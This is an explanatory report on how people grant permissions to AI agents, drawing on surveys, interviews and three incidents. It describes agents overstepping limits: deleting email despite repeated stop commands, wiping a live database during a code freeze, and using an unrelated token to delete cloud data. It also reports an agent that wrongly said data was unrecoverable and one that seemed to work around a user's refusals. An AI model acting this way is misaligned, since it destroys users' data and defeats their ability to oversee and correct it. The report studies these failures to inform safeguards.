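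Low use of shopping agents does not prove that people refuse to use them. Even a useful payment method can spread slowly. Forrester points out that more than a decade after Apple Pay launched, only one in four of the American online adults it surveyed had paid with it in the previous three months. Forestell writes that most current services still keep a person involved in the purchase, and that shops' security systems often block legitimate agents because the agents look like attackers.

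People may also allow more than they say they would. In Yan's simulated day, participants often approved kinds of action they had earlier ruled out. Someone who tells a pollster that AI may not spend their money might likewise approve a specific purchase. Experience could also change people's answers. In Accenture's survey, 31% said that a successful low-risk purchase would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents, provided that they had protections such as instant override. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted more automation for tasks they had already used AI for, although the people most open to AI may have tried it first.

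Researchers could measure the gap by asking a group of shoppers RTB House's question, giving each of them $250 to keep or spend, and letting them use a working agent a month later. Half would have seven days to return whatever the agent bought, and the other half could not return anything. Comparing each person's answer with what they let the agent buy would show whether surveys overstate willingness, and whether a return guarantee matters more once the money is their own.

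## Interviews with users and reports of agents that went too far

Programmers who use AI agents at work answer permission requests most days, so they can describe real decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115. The 107 respondents who had noticed an agent asking for permission, or weren't sure whether they had, also answered questions about how they handle the requests.

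Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Yet on another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. Some may keep track of what an agent is allowed to do without reading every prompt, or they may have only a rough idea of how attentive they are.

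None of these answers shows how many dangerous requests people would catch. Anthropic's records, in which users approve well over 90% of prompts, can't show that either. The testers who let through most of the planted commands might also have said they read carefully.

People were just as confident that they understood their agents. In the full sample, 73.0% said they fully understood what the agent does, but 62.6% sometimes doubted that it was doing what it claimed, so at least 35% gave both answers. Some interviewees explained that they understood the results they could see but not how the agent had reached them.

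### What makes a request acceptable

The survey also asked which requests people were more or less likely to grant than others, and which they would never grant.

| Request | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely | 98.1% |
| Access in an isolated or controlled environment | More likely | 82.2% |
| Access with clear limits | More likely | 81.3% |
| A request from a tool or vendor they trust | More likely | 57.0% |
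| Deleting files | Less likely | 69.2% |
| An action that does not fit the task | Less likely | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Never | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Never | 58.9% |
| Administrator access to the computer | Never | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Never | 23.4% |

People mostly relied on cues they could judge without working out exactly what a command does. One was scope, or how much the agent could reach or change. Several interviewees preferred the agent to stay within one file or folder, which limited how much they could lose. Another was whether the request fit the task. An agent that asks to change system settings while correcting a typo has probably misunderstood something.

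Users' caution also varied with the environment. Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox, and 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

Familiarity is a less reliable cue. People became more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with an agent, which is reasonable if the agent has performed well. But they also stopped reading requests that resembled earlier ones. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "after that, I stopped caring".

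Many of the 98.1% who were more willing to grant read-only access also said they would never grant access to sensitive data. This overlap must include at least 59% of respondents. Reading a file changes nothing on the computer, but if the agent sends a customer's records to an outside company's model, the user can't take them back. One interviewee was more comfortable when the model ran on their employer's own machines.

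Far more people said they were less likely to allow deletion than ruled it out. One interviewee asks the agent to explain proposed deletions, prefers to do the deleting themselves, and keeps backups. This fits the theory of checking, although the survey did not compare files with and without backups. The same person reported that an agent had once asked to delete the C drive, usually the main disk on a Windows computer.

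Respondents volunteered through professional contacts and social media, and more than half worked in Sweden or Brazil, so the percentages may not hold for programmers generally. Respondents who answered "never" may also be less strict in practice. In Yan's simulated day, participants chose "ask" for most of their standing rules and then approved many actions that went beyond the original request. A programmer also loses little by refusing to let a coding agent read her email, but someone who wants an agent to manage her inbox has to allow it.

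### Supervision before, during and after the work

Permission prompts are only one way to control an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom also worked there. They asked what people did before, during and after a task, so the categories partly reflect their questions.

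Developers put very different amounts of effort into setting limits. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings and had "not messed around with the configurations too much". Several felt they had little control over what the agent did.

In joint planning, developers draft a plan with the agent and divide the job into pieces that they can test separately. If the agent still misunderstands, some write the crucial lines of code themselves. Planning this way takes time at the start but leaves less to repair later. It is hard to know how much to explain, because agents often misinterpret vague plans, while spelling out every detail may take more time than the agent saves.

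Developers rarely monitored agents live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because developers assigned small tasks, which agents finished quickly. In the 2026 survey, by contrast, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Developers may have been assigning longer tasks by then, but people can also interrupt without watching closely. Some of the developers interviewed in 2025 noticed trouble only because the agent was taking unusually long. Redirecting the agent did not always work, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Starting again is only an annoyance when the agent is writing code, but it cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

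Most of the discussion was about reviewing finished work. One developer read and approved every line of code intended for a larger system, because colleagues' decisions depended on knowing exactly what it did. Another, with less at stake, was happy to let an agent "run wild" on prototypes. An agent asked to fix one problem may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to read everything again.

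To save time, developers often reviewed the agent's plan or test results instead of the work itself. Some read the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, but in the plan-checking experiment, a convincing plan did little to predict whether the agent would succeed. Others relied on the code passing its tests. That is a good check if the tests cover what the user wants, but an agent that misunderstands a request can make the same mistake in both the code and its tests.

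Developers also skimmed summaries of the changes, and some trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". People may therefore check least effectively where they are least able to recognise an error. Deadlines make checking worse, and one of the practitioners interviewed in 2026 said that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything".

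Some people interviewed in 2026 had also seen agents overreach. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee felt it had found a way around the refusals. It may instead have found a harmless alternative, as agents are designed to do, but the interviewee could not tell.

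### Three documented failures

Published accounts of failures describe what happened in more detail than a survey can. They don't show how often agents fail, because few people write about tasks an agent did correctly, and many small errors go unreported. They also tend to come from people with large audiences or companies with products to defend. But a single case can show that a safeguard isn't enough by itself.

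In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about the incident. She had asked the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting old mail in bulk. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it continued. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

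Yue explained that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue working. She wrote that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. The task was the same, but the test inbox was never large enough to expose the problem, so those weeks were a poor guide to how the agent would perform on the real one.

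TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it attempted to delete emails. One comment in the agent's commands mentions moving old messages to the trash, and email services usually let people restore messages from there for a while. If the agent only moved messages to the trash, the deletions were probably reversible.

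According to OpenClaw's release notes, version 2026.2.24 added more phrases that stop the agent, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", two of the messages Yue had sent. The phrase has to be the entire message, though, and the examples in the notes do not include her other command, "Stop don't do anything". A user in a panic may not remember the right words, so a stop button that works from a phone would be safer.

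In the second case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the programming company Replit. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs events for software entrepreneurs. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that on the ninth day, he found the agent had deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software.

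The agent told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. Vanlightly writes that he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and it worked, but HackerNoon writes that Replit restored the database. Replit had already explained, in documentation quoted by The Stack, that a rollback reverses database changes along with everything else done since the chosen checkpoint, so he could undo the deletion but would lose any later work.

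SaaStr later explained that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and so could not guide users towards recovery. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the agent also apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part". Such an apology is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a fluent confession even if it has no information about why it acted. This agent had also just been wrong about whether the data was recoverable.

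Replit then separated the database that developers experiment on from the live one, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's chief executive said the company was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. Replit still warns in its documentation that publishing some database changes can cause data loss.

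In April 2026, an agent deleted data belonging to PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses depend on. The agent was working on another task when it had a problem with its login details. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, told Information Age that the agent decided "entirely on its own initiative" to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token (a kind of password for software) unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone watching to intervene.

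Crane said PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web addresses and did not know the token could also delete live data. The newest backups were in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too. Anthropic's account of overeager agents includes a similar case.

Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data. The deletion was therefore reversible only with outside help, the last of the five grades on Zhang and colleagues' scale. Crane says he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which an ordinary customer might not manage. Before the incident, people who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, presents the incident as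 a case for guardrails.

### Instructions and enforced limits

Yue and Lemkin both relied on instructions, which a model reads as text along with everything else. A model usually follows instructions, but it may misread one, give it too little weight or lose it. With an enforced limit, software outside the model blocks a forbidden action even if the agent proposes it. Yan makes this distinction when discussing Yue's case, and notes that Claude Code can enforce rules for particular commands, folders and websites.

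Users may not know whether their limits on an agent are enforced by settings or only written as instructions. Developers who set limits in advance used both, which Dhanorkar and colleagues count as one form of oversight. In the 2026 survey, 50.5% of respondents said they constrain agents beforehand, but that could mean blocking a folder or only telling the agent to stay out of it.

For each of the three failures, an enforced limit could have prevented or reduced the damage, but it would also have had a drawback.

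| Case | What the owner relied on | A limit that could have helped | Its drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's email | An instruction to wait for approval | Permission to read mail but not delete it | She would have to delete the messages herself |
| Lemkin's database | A code freeze and an instruction not to change code | No access to the live database | Someone still has to transfer approved changes |
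| PocketOS's data | A belief that the token was only for web addresses | A token that can't delete data | Each job needs its own token |

The PocketOS incident shows that an enforced limit protects people only if they know what it allows. Railway did restrict access, but the token allowed far more than Crane realised. Krebs (2026) quotes a technology editor who would not use agents like OpenClaw without first isolating them from the rest of the computer and restricting their network access. Isolation could protect other files, but it too would have failed to save Yue's email, because she had deliberately given the agent access to it.

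Enforced limits also convey little about what the user wants. The agent that changed extra projects stayed inside its permitted workspace, and no folder setting could have specified which project its user meant. Instructions are therefore still necessary, even though an agent may fail to follow them.

*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that users be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single step. For example, someone who won't let an agent read a file of passwords may also want to forbid anything that requires one of those passwords. Software can easily block access to the file, but it may not detect every action that uses a password from it. The user is safer if she never gives the agent a password that grants more access than the task requires.
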